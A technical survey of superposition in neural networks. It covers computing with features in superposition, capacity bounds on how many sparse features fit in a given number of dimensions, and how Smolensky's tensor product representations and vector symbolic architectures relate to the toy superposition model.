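These networks only store and recover features. A transformer might likewise compress features to pass them on and decompress them before use, as has been proposed for fibres between brain areas. Elhage and colleagues made the stronger claim that a network can compute with features while they are in superposition. They suggested that real networks may be "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks" that have one neuron per feature and no interference.

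Testing this requires a task that can't be done without the hidden layer's nonlinearity. Elhage and colleagues first added a ReLU to the hidden layer of the storage model. If this layer had a bias, training made it positive, which kept the neurons in the range where a ReLU has no effect. They then chose the absolute value, which two ReLU neurons can compute exactly:

|*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

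Each input feature was now zero or a random number between −1 and 1, and the network had to output the absolute value of each feature. The weights into and out of the hidden layer could differ. With three features and six neurons, the trained network implemented the formula above, with one neuron for the positive side of each feature and one for the negative side.

The main experiment had 100 features and only 40 neurons, enough to compute 20 absolute values exactly. Each feature was 0.8 times as important as the one before. When features were active all the time or 30% of the time, each neuron responded to a single feature. At 10%, a few neurons became slightly polysemantic. At 1%, neurons for the most important features mostly responded to just one, while others were highly polysemantic. At 0.1%, all the neurons were highly polysemantic, and the network still computed useful approximations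 of the absolute values.

Elhage and colleagues worked out part of the mechanism in a network with only a little superposition. A neuron might have input weights of 2 for feature A and −½ for feature B, and output weights of ½ to A and 2 to B. If A is 1, the neuron's activity is 2, which sends the correct value of 1 to A's output but also a false 4 to B's. If B is −1, the activity is ½, which sends the correct value of 1 to B's output and a false signal of only ¼ to A's. A second neuron strongly inhibits B's output when A would disturb it. B's output is then too low instead of too high, and the final ReLU limits the error by turning anything below zero into zero.

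This experiment shows that computation in superposition is possible, but not how much a network gains from it. Superposition appeared when the features became sparser, which also changes the task, so Elhage and colleagues couldn't compare the losses. The absolute value is also computed for each feature separately, while real tasks often combine features, such as detecting that something is both red and a circle. Elhage and colleagues left open whether their example was representative.

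In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) constructed a layer that computes the logical AND of every pair among *m* features, up to a small error, using about *m*^(2/3) neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. With a thousand times as many features, there are about a million times as many pairs, but the layer needs only about a hundred times as many neurons. Interference would build up over many layers, so they added layers that correct errors. The resulting network of width *d* can imitate a sparse logical circuit of width about *d*^1.5 and considerable depth, which comes close to the 2022 idea of simulating a larger network.

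Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that, for a broad class of tasks including logical operations on pairs of features, *n* neurons can compute at most about *n*²/log *n* output features. Storing features without computing them can take exponentially fewer neurons, so a layer may hold far more features than it could compute. The limit comes from counting parameters, because a network's weights must determine which of many possible tasks it performs. Computing the AND of every pair is a single fixed task, so the construction by Hänni and colleagues can use fewer neurons than the limit would suggest.

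Adler and Shavit also gave constructions that nearly reach their limit. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), these constructions do better than *d*^1.5 because they apply a threshold after each stage, whereas the design by Hänni and colleagues carries approximate values forward. All these constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. The absolute-value experiment shows that training does find them for one simple task.

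### Polysemantic neurons, rotated features and superposition

Polysemantic neurons, superposition and *rotated features*, which have orthogonal directions that don't line up with individual neurons, can each occur without the other two.

Suppose a layer has three neurons, and red activates the first and third while circle activates the second and third. The third neuron is polysemantic because it responds to both features. The layer has no superposition, because it represents only two features in three dimensions. Rotation doesn't explain the polysemanticity either, because the feature directions have a dot product of 0.5 and no rotation can make them orthogonal.

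Features can be rotated without superposition, as when the eight colour and shape features lie along eight orthogonal directions in an eight-dimensional residual stream, at an angle to its coordinates. Those coordinates have no special role, so the stream has no neurons that could be polysemantic. In an MLP layer, the same rotation can make every neuron respond to every feature. Elhage and colleagues point out that such a code is as distributed as possible but has no superposition.

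Superposition occurs without polysemantic neurons if a two-dimensional residual stream represents three features as directions 120 degrees apart. The residual stream has no neurons to be polysemantic, and three directions in a plane can't be a rotated set of orthogonal ones. In a layer where neurons matter, however, superposition always makes features share neurons, because there are more features than neurons and every feature has to affect at least one neuron.

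We therefore can't safely infer superposition from polysemantic neurons, which respond to several features. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) reports signs that training can produce such neurons even when the network doesn't need them. It describes a layer as computing in superposition if the layer has fewer neurons than output features. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues' best evidence that their toy model applied to real networks was that it matched observations of polysemantic neurons, but rotation or training accidents could also explain some of those observations.

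## How many items fit before they interfere

Training can make a small network represent more features than it has dimensions. How many more depends on how many are active at once and on how the next layer reads them. The sources use different notation, so here *m* is the number of dimensions, *n* the number of possible items or features, and *k* the number present at once. The running example has a million possible features, of which 20 are active.

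### Adding up the intrusions

Exact unbinding fails when a structure has more roles than role units. Smolensky's Theorem 3.5 covers this case for strings of any length. Each position has a role vector drawn at random from all vectors of length one in *m* dimensions, and the network reads a role by using its own vector. The intrusion of one role into another is then the cosine of the angle between them. Ignoring the sign, its average size is

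√(2 / (π(*m* − 1)))

The proof averages the cosine over the sphere of all possible role vectors. The vectors at an angle θ from the role being read form a smaller sphere of radius sin θ, whose size is proportional to sinᵐ⁻²θ. When *m* is large, this size is tiny unless θ is close to 90 degrees, so nearly every random vector is nearly orthogonal to the role being read. The average cosine is the integral of sinᵐ⁻²θ cos θ, which is 1/(*m* − 1), times twice the ratio of two sphere sizes. That ratio is about √((*m* − 1)/2π). As a rough check, Smolensky considers *m* orthogonal roles and one more that is equally close to all of them. Its dot product with each is 1/√*m*, so intrusions should shrink as 1/√*m*.

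With 1,000 role units, the average intrusion is 0.025. If the structure has *k* bindings, the other *k* − 1 all intrude on the one being read, and their sizes add up to the strength of the correct filler when

*k* = √(π(*m* − 1)/2) + 1

which is about 41 for 1,000 units. The number of possible roles doesn't appear in the formula. Strings can be as long as we like, provided that few positions are filled, but doubling the number of bindings takes four times as many units.

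Smolensky called this estimate very conservative, because intrusions have both signs and partly cancel. The average squared cosine between two random roles is exactly 1/*m*, and for independent roles the squares add up, so the total intrusion with signs included is typically √((*k* − 1)/*m*). For 41 bindings in 1,000 dimensions that is a fifth of the signal, and it equals the signal at 1,001 bindings. The number of bindings that fit therefore grows in proportion to *m* instead of its square root. Later results split in the same way, depending on whether they allow for all the interference having the same sign or only for the typical amount.

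The theorem also assumes that the network reads one role already known to be filled. If the network has to determine which roles are filled, it must also check the empty ones, so the largest chance intrusion matters more than the average. An empty role gives a reading of about √(*k*/*m*), and the largest of *n* such readings is roughly √(2 ln *n*) times as big, or 5.3 times for *n* = 1 million. To keep it below one half, *m* must be at least about 8*k* ln *n*, which is 2,200 in the running example. Nearly all the later counts contain a logarithm for this reason.

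### False recall in a memory of on/off units

Rosenfeld and Touretzky (1988), in *Coarse-Coded Symbol Memories and Their Properties*, had already derived a count that includes this logarithm. Their memory has *m* on/off units, and each of *n* symbols has a pattern consisting of a subset of those units. Storing a symbol switches on every unit in its pattern. Activations don't add, so a unit shared by two stored symbols is just on. A symbol counts as present if all its units are on.

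As a memory stores more symbols, their patterns can together cover the whole pattern of a symbol that was not stored. Rosenfeld and Touretzky call this false recall a *ghost*. In general, you can't tell a ghost from a stored symbol by looking at the memory. Rosenfeld and Touretzky define capacity as the largest number of stored symbols *k* for which the probability of any ghost stays below a chosen limit *P*.

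Their simplest scheme puts each unit into each symbol's pattern at random, with probability *s*. A unit exposes an absent symbol if it belongs to the symbol's pattern and is still off after *k* symbols have been stored, which has probability *s*(1 − *s*)ᵏ. The symbol is a ghost if none of the *m* units exposes it. Over all *n* symbols, the chance of a ghost is about

*P* ≈ *n*[1 − *s*(1 − *s*)ᵏ]ᵐ

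The best choice is *s* = 1/(*k* + 1), which leaves about 37% of the units off when the memory is full. For large *k* this gives

*m* ≈ e · *k* · ln(*n*/*P*)

where e is 2.718. Storing 20 symbols out of a million with a 1% chance of a ghost takes about 1,000 units, with about 48 in each pattern.

Rosenfeld and Touretzky tested the formula on the working memory of DCPS, the network by Touretzky and Hinton that stored triples of letters. The memory had 2,000 units for 15,625 possible triples, and each unit responded to 216 of them. In each of 10,000 trials, they stored random triples until the first ghost appeared. At a 1% chance of a ghost, the memory held 48 triples, and the formula predicted 51. Their shorter paper, *Scaling Properties of Coarse-Coded Symbol Memories*, reports the same good agreement. They found Smolensky's tensor products with self-addressing unbinding difficult to analyse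 and couldn't give a formula for them.

Other schemes gave similar counts. If all patterns have the same size, the running example takes about 790 units. Rosenfeld and Touretzky also considered a scheme with no overlap, which divides the units into *k* slots and writes one symbol's binary code into each, along with the code's complement to prevent ghosts. For 20 symbols out of a million, that is 20 slots of 40 units, or 800 units. These slots work like the registers in a conventional computer, yet they need about as many units as the distributed schemes. The logarithm in the unit count therefore doesn't depend on distributed coding. It takes about 20 bits to identify one symbol out of a million, and any memory has to hold 20 such identifiers in some form.

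They also looked for patterns that rule out ghosts entirely. If every pattern has *L* units and no two patterns share more than (*L* − 1)/*k*, then *k* stored symbols can't cover another pattern. They estimated that such a scheme could have at most e^(0.367*m*/*k*) symbols, which would mean the guarantee needs almost no extra units. But that limit is far too high when *k* is large, because it assumes patterns that each use about a third of the units. In a large family of such patterns, two patterns share on average about a third of their units, while a guarantee for 20 symbols allows them to share only a twentieth. The patterns must therefore be much smaller, with at most about *m*/*k* units each, and the same formula then requires *m* to be at least roughly *k*² ln *n*/ln *k*. Ruling out every error therefore takes nearly *k* times as many units as making errors rare.

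### Storing and recovering

In theory, units with continuous values can do better than on/off units. If any 2*k* feature directions in a linear representation are linearly independent (the spark condition), every list with at most *k* nonzero feature strengths gives a different activation vector, because two such lists differ in at most 2*k* places. Random directions in 2*k* dimensions satisfy this condition, so 40 dimensions are enough to give every combination of 20 features out of a million its own vector.

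This only shows that the vector contains the information. Finding the features would mean searching through about 10¹⁰¹ possible sets of 20, and a tiny error in the vector could lead to a completely different set.

Compressed sensing is about recovering the list in practice. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, state its central result, which dates from 2006. There are *n* directions in

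*m* = O(*k* log(*n*/*k*))

dimensions such that the following procedure recovers every list with at most *k* nonzero strengths exactly. (The O means "at most a constant times".) Among all the lists that would produce the observed vector, choose the one whose strengths have the smallest sum of absolute values. This is the penalty |*x*| from sparse coding, except that here the reader knows the directions in advance. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, cites a matching lower bound from 2010, which says that recovery needs at least this order of dimensions if small errors in the vector are to cause only small errors in the list.

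In the running example, *k* ln(*n*/*k*) is 20 × ln 50,000, or about 216. The theorem does not specify the constant, so the actual number of dimensions is some multiple of this.

Elhage and colleagues used the lower bound to limit how much superposition a layer can have. They held the rate at which each feature is active fixed. If every feature is active with probability *p*, then *k* is about *pn*, and the bound becomes

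*m* ≥ *C* · *n* · *p* ln(1/*p*)

for some constant *C*. The number of features is then at most proportional to the number of dimensions. If each feature is active on one input in 50,000, as in the running example, a dimension has room for at most about 4,600/*C* features. If each is active on one input in a hundred, it has room for about 22/*C*.

This doesn't contradict the claim that the number of features can grow exponentially with the dimension, because that claim keeps *k*, the number of active features, fixed. If *k* stays at 20, for example, each additional block of dimensions multiplies the number of possible features. But a model that learns another million features of the same rarity will usually have more features active on each input, and then the linear count applies. Which count applies to language models depends on whether larger models represent rarer features.

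### Reading with one linear step

A transformer layer can't run an optimisation before it uses a feature. Garg and colleagues therefore distinguish linear representation from *linear accessibility*, which means that a weighted sum of the activations recovers each feature's strength to within some error ε. Elhage and colleagues had treated the two as equivalent, but compressed sensing assumes only linear representation.

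A small example by Ivanitskiy and colleagues shows how much can be lost by reading features in a single step. It has 50 on/off features in 25 dimensions, and the dot product of any two feature directions is either 1/7 or −1/7. If *k* features are active, the reading for an absent feature can be as high as *k*/7, and the reading for an active one can be as low as 1 − (*k* − 1)/7. With three active features, the highest false reading is 3/7 and the lowest true reading is 5/7, so a threshold between them always works. With four, both can be 4/7, so no threshold works for every combination. They nevertheless show a combination of six features that the threshold identifies perfectly.

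Garg and colleagues found the price of a guarantee for every combination. Suppose that strengths lie between −1 and 1 and that the dot product of any two directions is below ε/*k*. Then *k* active features together add less than ε of interference to any readout, even if it all has the same sign. Directions whose entries are randomly 1/√*m* or −1/√*m* achieve this, with a dimension of

*m* = O(*k*² log *n* / ε²)

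For 20 out of a million features and an error below one half, the formula gives about 103,000 dimensions if we want the random choice to succeed with 99% probability. This is still superposition, since there are almost ten features per dimension.

Their main result is that no other choice of directions and readouts can do much better. The number of dimensions must be at least of order

(*k*²/log *k*) · log(*n*/*k*)

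The proof uses the table of dot products between every readout vector and every feature direction, which would ideally have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A layer with *m* dimensions can only produce tables of rank *m* or less, and a 2003 theorem by Noga Alon shows that a low-rank table can't be very close to the ideal one. Applying the theorem to each large subset of the features shows that the subset contains at least one pair that interferes by more than ε/*k*. A result from graph theory then shows that some feature interferes this strongly with at least 2*k* others. At least *k* of these interferences have the same sign, so if those *k* features are active together, the total exceeds ε.

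The bound also holds for on/off features that a network identifies with a bias and a threshold, so the ReLU doesn't remove the factor of *k*². This is consistent with the toy model, where the ReLU made superposition worthwhile, because the toy network minimised its average error, whereas the bound applies to the worst combination of features, which might never occur.

Vompa's guarantee is for typical cases. It fixes the active features first and then draws the directions at random. Without other noise, every readout is within ε of the correct value with probability at least 1 − δ if

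*m* ≥ (2*k*/ε²) ln(2*n*/δ)

To keep the error below one half with a 1% chance of failure, the running example needs about 3,100 dimensions instead of 103,000. The required number of dimensions is proportional to *k*, the number of active features, because interference with random signs grows like √*k*, as in the corrected version of Smolensky's estimate. In simulations with up to 4,096 features and 24 active, a normal approximation closely predicted the failure rate when failures were rare.

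By Vompa's theorem, any particular combination will probably be read correctly, but one fixed set of directions can still have combinations that are read incorrectly. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove a similar result for their model with a threshold. If features are active at random, well-spread directions allow *k* up to order *m*/log *n*, but a guarantee over all combinations requires *k* to be at most of order √*m*.

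Neither condition holds in a trained network, because features in text don't occur in random combinations and training doesn't produce random directions. A network could exceed the typical count by giving orthogonal directions to features that often occur together, as the toy networks did. It could also fall short of that count if the combinations that matter are among those that interfere too much.

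Identifying which features are active also differs from recovering their strengths. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* reports experiments on a 256-dimensional layer with few enough active features that a threshold identified them exactly in at least 95% of trials. A linear readout of the same activations still had a typical error of 0.088 per feature, almost exactly the smallest error possible for a linear readout.

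### Directions need not be nearly orthogonal

In the linear case, interference depends on the dot product between one feature's readout vector and another feature's direction. Garg and colleagues show that it can stay small even when all the feature directions are very similar. They start with nearly orthogonal directions, then add one long vector to every direction and a different long vector, nearly orthogonal to the first, to every readout vector. This makes any two directions almost parallel, and likewise any two readout vectors, while each feature's direction becomes almost orthogonal to its own readout vector.

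Smolensky's exact unbinding can separate similar roles, but at most *m* of them in *m* dimensions. Garg and colleagues show that approximate readout allows similar directions even when the number of items, *n*, is much larger than *m*.

The nearly orthogonal directions in the usual statement of the superposition hypothesis are therefore one solution among several. Garg and colleagues also prove that directions must be nearly orthogonal if they and their readouts all have length close to one and the errors are small. A transformer need not keep its vectors that short, so large dot products between feature directions don't prove that the features interfere.

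### Many decisions from one vector

A network often needs a combination of features, such as "red and a circle". Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, calculated how many dimensions a layer needs for the next layer to detect every pair of active features. Each feature is on or off and has a random direction, and a random *k* of them are active. For each pair, a unit adds the readings of the two features and applies a threshold. Without interference, the sum is 2 if both features are active and 1 or 0 otherwise, so the obvious threshold is 1.5.

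The layer needs more dimensions to make the average number of wrong outputs approach zero than to make all outputs correct with probability approaching one. Errors come in groups because one feature with an unusually high reading can spoil many pairs, so a few bad inputs can make the average large even though most inputs have no errors. Raising the threshold above 1.5 reduces errors. At 1.5, the undisturbed sums for one and two active features are equally far from the threshold, but pairs with one active feature need a larger margin because there are far more of them.

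When *k* is very small compared with *n*, the four combinations of criterion and threshold require 16, 8, 4 and 2 times *k* ln *n* dimensions. With a million features and 20 active, *k* is not nearly small enough for these multiples to apply. The fuller formulas give between 3,200 and 5,400 dimensions, so the choice of criterion matters much less. These figures cover only the width of the stored vector. The next layer has a separate unit for each of the 500 billion pairs of features, so the result doesn't conflict with the limits on how many features a given number of neurons can compute.

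The table below gives the number of dimensions each result requires when 20 of a million features are active. The figures for random patterns and directions allow a 1% chance of failure, and the readout errors are below one half.

| Result | What has to work | Growth of *m* | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique vectors | telling all combinations apart, with no noise | 2*k* | 40 |
| Compressed sensing | recovering every combination by optimisation | *k* log(*n*/*k*) | 216 times a constant |
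| Smolensky | reading one filled role, with intrusions adding up to the signal | *k*² | 231 |
| Rosenfeld and Touretzky | recalling on/off patterns, usually without ghosts | *k* log *n* | 1,000 |
| Vompa | reading all features linearly, for a typical combination | *k* log *n* | 3,100 |
| Li and colleagues | detecting all pairs, for typical combinations | *k* log *n* | 3,200 to 5,400 |
| Garg and colleagues | reading all features linearly, for every combination | *k*² log *n* | 103,000 |

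The last figure is enough but may not be necessary, because the upper and lower bounds for that case differ by a factor of about log *k*.

### Which counts are older than 2022

Most of these counts are older than the superposition hypothesis. By 1988, Rosenfeld and Touretzky had shown that *k* log *n* units can hold *k* of *n* overlapping patterns with few errors. In 1990, Smolensky gave his square-root estimate and noted that random signs make it too pessimistic. The theorem on recovery by optimisation dates from 2006, and the lower bound that Elhage and colleagues borrowed from 2010.

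The count for a typical linear readout is also older. Vompa notes that the *k* log *n* rate matches a 2021 result by Thomas and others in hyperdimensional computing, which stores items by adding random vectors. Vompa extends it by letting features vary in strength and treating interference separately for active and inactive features. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that researchers in compressed sensing had already observed a gap between typical and worst cases.

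For worst-case linear readout, Garg and colleagues describe the construction behind their upper bound as standard. Their lower bound is new, and it covers readouts that differ from the feature directions. It quantifies the 2022 distinction between having a feature in a layer and being able to use it in one step, since the second takes roughly *k* times as many dimensions. The exact constants for detecting pairs are also new, as are the limits on computing with features in superposition, which earlier counts of stored items did not address.

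## How the tensor product and superposition formulas map onto each other

Smolensky's formula for a structure and the toy model's formula for a hidden layer are both sums of vectors:

**s** = Σₖ **f**ₖ ⊗ **r**ₖ

**h** = Σᵢ *x*ᵢ*W*ᵢ

We can rewrite either formula as a case of the other. This follows from the definitions alone, so it holds for any vectors. The result depends on whether we treat features as roles or treat filler-role pairs as features.

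### Features as roles

Each feature of the toy model can be treated as a role, with its direction *W*ᵢ as the role vector and its strength *x*ᵢ as the filler. Smolensky's fillers are vectors, so we treat the strength as a vector with one entry. The outer product of (*x*ᵢ) and *W*ᵢ is a table with a single row, *x*ᵢ*W*ᵢ, and adding up these rows over all features gives **h**. The hidden layer is therefore a tensor product representation with one filler unit and *m* role units, and its *m* neurons are the binding units.

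The toy model reads feature *i* by taking the dot product of **h** and *W*ᵢ, which gives

‖*W*ᵢ‖²*x*ᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (*W*ⱼ · *W*ᵢ)*x*ⱼ

This is self-addressing unbinding. If we divide by ‖*W*ᵢ‖², we get *x*ᵢ plus the sum of every other strength multiplied by its intrusion, as Smolensky defined it. In the pentagon, the intrusion between neighbours is cos 72°, or 0.31, and the bias has to remove the resulting false readout.

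| Toy model | Tensor product representation |
|---|---|
| feature | role |
| strength of a feature | filler with one entry |
| direction of a feature | role vector |
| inactive feature | empty role |
| more features than dimensions | more roles than role units, so no exact unbinding |
| ReLU and bias | an added cleanup step |

The ReLU and the bias have no counterpart in Smolensky's formula, but they do a similar job to comparing a readout with the possible fillers. If the possible fillers are "cat" and "mouse", the network can choose the one closer to the readout. A filler that is a strength can be any number between 0 and 1, so the network has no short list to choose from. But if features are sparse, most fillers are zero, so it helps to set every small readout to zero.

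This mapping makes Smolensky's results on intrusion apply to the toy model, but we learn little about a network from it, because any weighted sum of vectors fits it. It also doesn't solve the binding problem, because "red" and "circle" are separate roles and nothing records that they belong together. Each role should have one filler, but two red things give the "red" role two fillers, and their strengths add up, so two faint reds look the same as one strong red.

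### Filler-role pairs as features

We can instead count each filler-role pair, such as "cat as subject", as one feature. Its direction is the outer product **f** ⊗ **r**, written out as one long list of numbers. The dot product of two such directions is

Σᵢ Σⱼ (*f*ᵢ*r*ⱼ)(*f*′ᵢ*r*′ⱼ) = (**f** · **f**′)(**r** · **r**′)

In the earlier example, the vectors for cat and mouse have a dot product of 1, and the subject and object roles have a dot product of 0.6. The tables for "cat as subject" and "mouse as object" therefore have a dot product of 0.6.

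The Gram matrix of the filler-role pairs factorises, because each entry is the product of one entry from the fillers' Gram matrix and one from the roles'. With 100 fillers and 100 roles, the roughly 50 million overlaps between the 10,000 pairs all follow from 9,900 overlaps among the fillers and among the roles. Like the toy model's hidden layer, a tensor product representation is a sum of feature directions, but the overlaps between its directions obey this product rule.

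An arbitrary dictionary need not obey this rule, and even an orderly code can break it. In the eight-unit code for coloured shapes, scaled so that each item has length one, "red circle" has a dot product of 0.5 with both "red square" and "blue circle". Under the product rule, the dot product of "red circle" and "blue square" would be 0.25, but it is 0 because they share no units. The code adds colour and shape instead of multiplying them, so its overlaps are averages of the colour and shape overlaps.

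The filler-role pairs are in superposition if the fillers or the roles are linearly dependent. Suppose 10,000 words have vectors in 1,000 dimensions, and ten roles have orthogonal vectors in ten dimensions. The 100,000 pairs then share 10,000 binding units, so the layer has superposition in the 2022 sense. Unbinding still recovers every word's vector exactly, because the roles are linearly independent. With one filler per role, at most ten of the 100,000 features can be active, so the representation is also always sparse.

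The product rule distributes interference unevenly. Random fillers and random roles in 100 dimensions each give 10,000 binding units. Two pairs that share neither filler nor role typically overlap by about 0.01, the same as two random directions in 10,000 dimensions. Pairs that share one of them overlap by about 0.1. If each role has only one filler, pairs with the same role are never active together, so their larger overlap causes no interference. Pairs with the same filler can be active together, as in the string "aba", so they can interfere.

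Zhang and McCoy have published a version of this mapping for sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. They constructed an autoencoder directly from a tensor product model of a network's activations, without training it, and gave it one feature for each filler-role pair. To compute the feature for filler **f** and role *j*, the autoencoder recovers the table of binding activities, unbinds role *j* with its unbinding vector, takes the dot product of the result with **f** and applies a ReLU. This eliminates interference between roles but not between fillers. The toy model instead reads each feature along the same direction that stores it.

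Their version covers only part of the algebra. They gave the role vectors at least as many dimensions as there were roles, and did not cover approximate unbinding, which would allow more roles than dimensions. In their model, each pair is either present or absent, whereas features in a sparse autoencoder or the toy model vary in strength.

### Nine pairs in four dimensions

Suppose three colours have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, and so do three shapes. Any two colours then have a dot product of −1/2, as do any two shapes. The outer products have 2 × 2 = 4 entries, so the nine coloured shapes share four dimensions. The product rule gives their overlaps:

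- Two items with the same colour or the same shape overlap by −1/2.
- Two items that differ in both overlap by (−1/2) × (−1/2) = 1/4.

By the toy model's measure of dimensionality, each feature in a triangle gets 2/3 of a dimension. Dimensionalities also multiply under the tensor product, so each coloured shape gets 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 of a dimension.

The table shows what we get by reading every item along its own direction, before any threshold.

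| Item read out | Red circle alone | Red circle and blue square | Red circle and red square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 1 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| Red square | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Red triangle | −0.5 | −0.25 | −1 |
| Green circle | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Green square | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Green triangle | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Blue circle | −0.5 | −1 | −0.25 |
| Blue square | 0.25 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
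| Blue triangle | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.5 |

With one item, any threshold between 0.25 and 1 identifies it. With a red circle and a blue square, any threshold between 0.5 and 1.25 identifies both. The blue circle and the red square, which caused the binding problem in the eight-unit code, now have the lowest readouts. Each of the eighteen scenes with two items that differ in both colour and shape has its own vector.

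The red circle and the red square do not work. Because the three shapes sum to zero, circle + square is the same vector as −triangle, and because the three colours sum to zero, −red is the same as green + blue. Therefore

red ⊗ (circle + square) = −red ⊗ triangle = (green + blue) ⊗ triangle

so the scene has the same vector as a green triangle beside a blue triangle. Each of the nine scenes with two items of one colour coincides in this way with a scene that has two items of one shape. The 36 possible scenes of two items therefore have only 27 vectors.

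This ambiguity comes from the product rule, not from having only four dimensions. With nine random directions in four dimensions, every set of four is almost certainly linearly independent, so each scene of two items has its own vector. But random directions would lose the similarity between a red circle and a red square that makes the tensor product useful for generalisation.

### Opposite directions collapse

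The toy model often places two features in opposite directions, because a ReLU removes the negative interference. This arrangement fails if both fillers and roles use it. Suppose red and green are opposite directions in a plane, with blue and yellow opposite each other along the perpendicular axis, and arrange circle, square, triangle and star in the same way. Then green is −red, square is −circle, and

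green ⊗ square = (−red) ⊗ (−circle) = red ⊗ circle

A green square has the same vector as a red circle. Every item shares its vector with one other item, so the sixteen items have only eight distinct vectors. No readout can distinguish two items that share a vector, even if the scene contains only one item and the readout is nonlinear.

Either set is harmless on its own if its members appear one at a time. But the product rule multiplies two overlaps of −1 to give 1, so the interference becomes positive and the ReLU can no longer remove it. The same happens more mildly with the triangles, where two overlaps of −1/2 produce a false readout of 1/4.

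One remedy is to use opposite directions for only one of the sets. If the four shapes have four orthogonal directions and the colours remain in two opposite pairs, the sixteen items occupy eight dimensions and the overlaps between different items are all 0 or −1. A ReLU can then read any scene with at most one colour for each shape. A red circle and a green circle in the same scene would still cancel out.

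### Compressing the outer product

The tensor product's main cost is that the table has many more entries than the filler or the role. Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, compressed it with *circular convolution*, which combines two vectors of length *m* into a third of the same length:

*t*ⱼ = Σₖ *c*ₖ*x*ⱼ₋ₖ

Subscripts wrap around, so that the entry before the first is the last. The products *c*ₖ*x*ₗ are the entries of the outer product, and each *t*ⱼ adds up the entries along one diagonal of the table, continuing at the opposite edge. With three entries in each vector, the table has nine products and the result has three sums:

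*t*₀ = *c*₀*x*₀ + *c*₂*x*₁ + *c*₁*x*₂

*t*₁ = *c*₁*x*₀ + *c*₀*x*₁ + *c*₂*x*₂

*t*₂ = *c*₂*x*₀ + *c*₁*x*₁ + *c*₀*x*₂

A similar operation, circular correlation, approximately undoes this. It sums products of entries of **t** and **c** so that *x*ⱼ appears multiplied by *c*₀² + *c*₁² + …, which is about 1 if **c** has length close to 1. The other terms have random signs and act as noise. This works if the entries of the vectors are random and independent, with mean zero and variance 1/*m*.

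The readout is noisy, so Plate added a separate memory that contains every item the system can produce and returns the one closest to the readout. This *clean-up memory* serves the same purpose as the toy model's ReLU and bias. But it is a bigger addition, because it has to store each item separately while the compressed vector holds only a few associations at a time.

Plate estimated the number of dimensions for *k* pairs of items, drawn from *n* possible items, with a probability *q* of any error, as

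*m* ≈ 4.5(*k* + 0.7) ln(*n*/30*q*⁴)

Storing three pairs of items from a set of 1,024, with a 1% chance of error, takes about 365 dimensions. The three pairs amount to less than 60 bits of information, which is why several pairs of vectors fit into one vector of the same length. The sum contains enough information to recognise the items but not to reconstruct them accurately.

Since the convolution of two vectors has the same length as each of them, it can be the filler of another role. A simulation with 512 dimensions represented "Mark ate the fish" as the sum of a vector for "eat", the agent role convolved with "Mark", and the object role convolved with "the fish". Unbinding the agent gave a vector whose dot product was 0.62 with "Mark", 0.47 with "John" and 0.41 with "Paul". The scores are similar because the names' vectors share features such as "person". When that sentence was nested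 inside "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish", unbinding two levels at once gave a vector that was only slightly more similar to "Mark" (0.27) than to "Paul" (0.23). Cleaning up the vector after the first level gives stronger results.

The requirement of random entries conflicts with the common practice of assigning one unit to each feature. Plate therefore suggested giving each feature a random vector as wide as the whole representation and adding the vectors of an item's features. The vector for Mark is the sum of vectors for "being", "person" and an identity unique to him. This sum is the toy model's formula for a hidden layer, with directions that the designer draws at random. Plate noted that the number of features would then be only loosely related to the number of dimensions. He also noted that such sums have the binding problem when there are several objects, and proposed convolving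 each object with a different role vector before adding.

### Vector symbolic architectures

Circular convolution is one of several ways to keep the dimension fixed. *Vector Symbolic Architectures as a Computing Framework for Nanoscale Hardware* (Kleyko, Davies and colleagues, 2021) describes the family of schemes that do this, known as *vector symbolic architectures* or hyperdimensional computing. They all start from random vectors, usually with more than a thousand dimensions, and combine them by addition, multiplication and permutation, which reorders a vector's entries in a fixed way.

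In one such scheme, every entry is 1 or −1, and multiplying two vectors entry by entry binds them. This keeps only the diagonal of the outer product. Multiplying by the same vector again undoes the binding, because 1 × 1 and (−1) × (−1) are both 1. A record about a country could be the sum

**country** ⊙ **USA** + **capital** ⊙ **Washington** + **currency** ⊙ **USD**

where ⊙ stands for entry-by-entry multiplication. Multiplying the whole sum by **capital** gives **Washington** plus noise from the other two terms, and a clean-up memory finds the closest match.

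The product rule for overlaps still holds approximately after compression. After dividing by the number of entries, the dot product of **a** ⊙ **b** and **c** ⊙ **d** is the average of (*a*ᵢ*c*ᵢ)(*b*ᵢ*d*ᵢ). If the vectors are otherwise unrelated, this is close to the average of *a*ᵢ*c*ᵢ times the average of *b*ᵢ*d*ᵢ, with an error of roughly 1/√*m*, or 0.03 in a thousand dimensions. If **b** and **d** are the same vector, the rule is exact. The collapse of opposite directions also remains, because identical tables are still identical after any compression.

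According to Kleyko and colleagues, "computing in superposition" distinguishes these schemes from conventional computing, where "superposition" has its older sense of addition. The simplest example is testing whether a set contains an item. The set is represented by the sum of its members' vectors, so a single dot product compares the item with all the members at once, as in a data structure called a Bloom filter. Computing in superposition also works for more complicated operations because multiplication distributes over addition, so **c** ⊙ (**a** + **b**) = **c** ⊙ **a** + **c** ⊙ **b**.

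Their method for finding a piece of text inside a longer string uses this property. For the string "hello", it defines six states, one for each position before, between or after the letters. Each transition is the product of a state, the next letter and a permuted copy of the following state, and one vector holds the sum of all the transitions. Multiplying this vector by the current state and an input letter, then reversing the permutation, gives the next state plus noise. If the current state is itself a sum of several states, the same multiplication advances all of them, so the search can follow every starting position at once.

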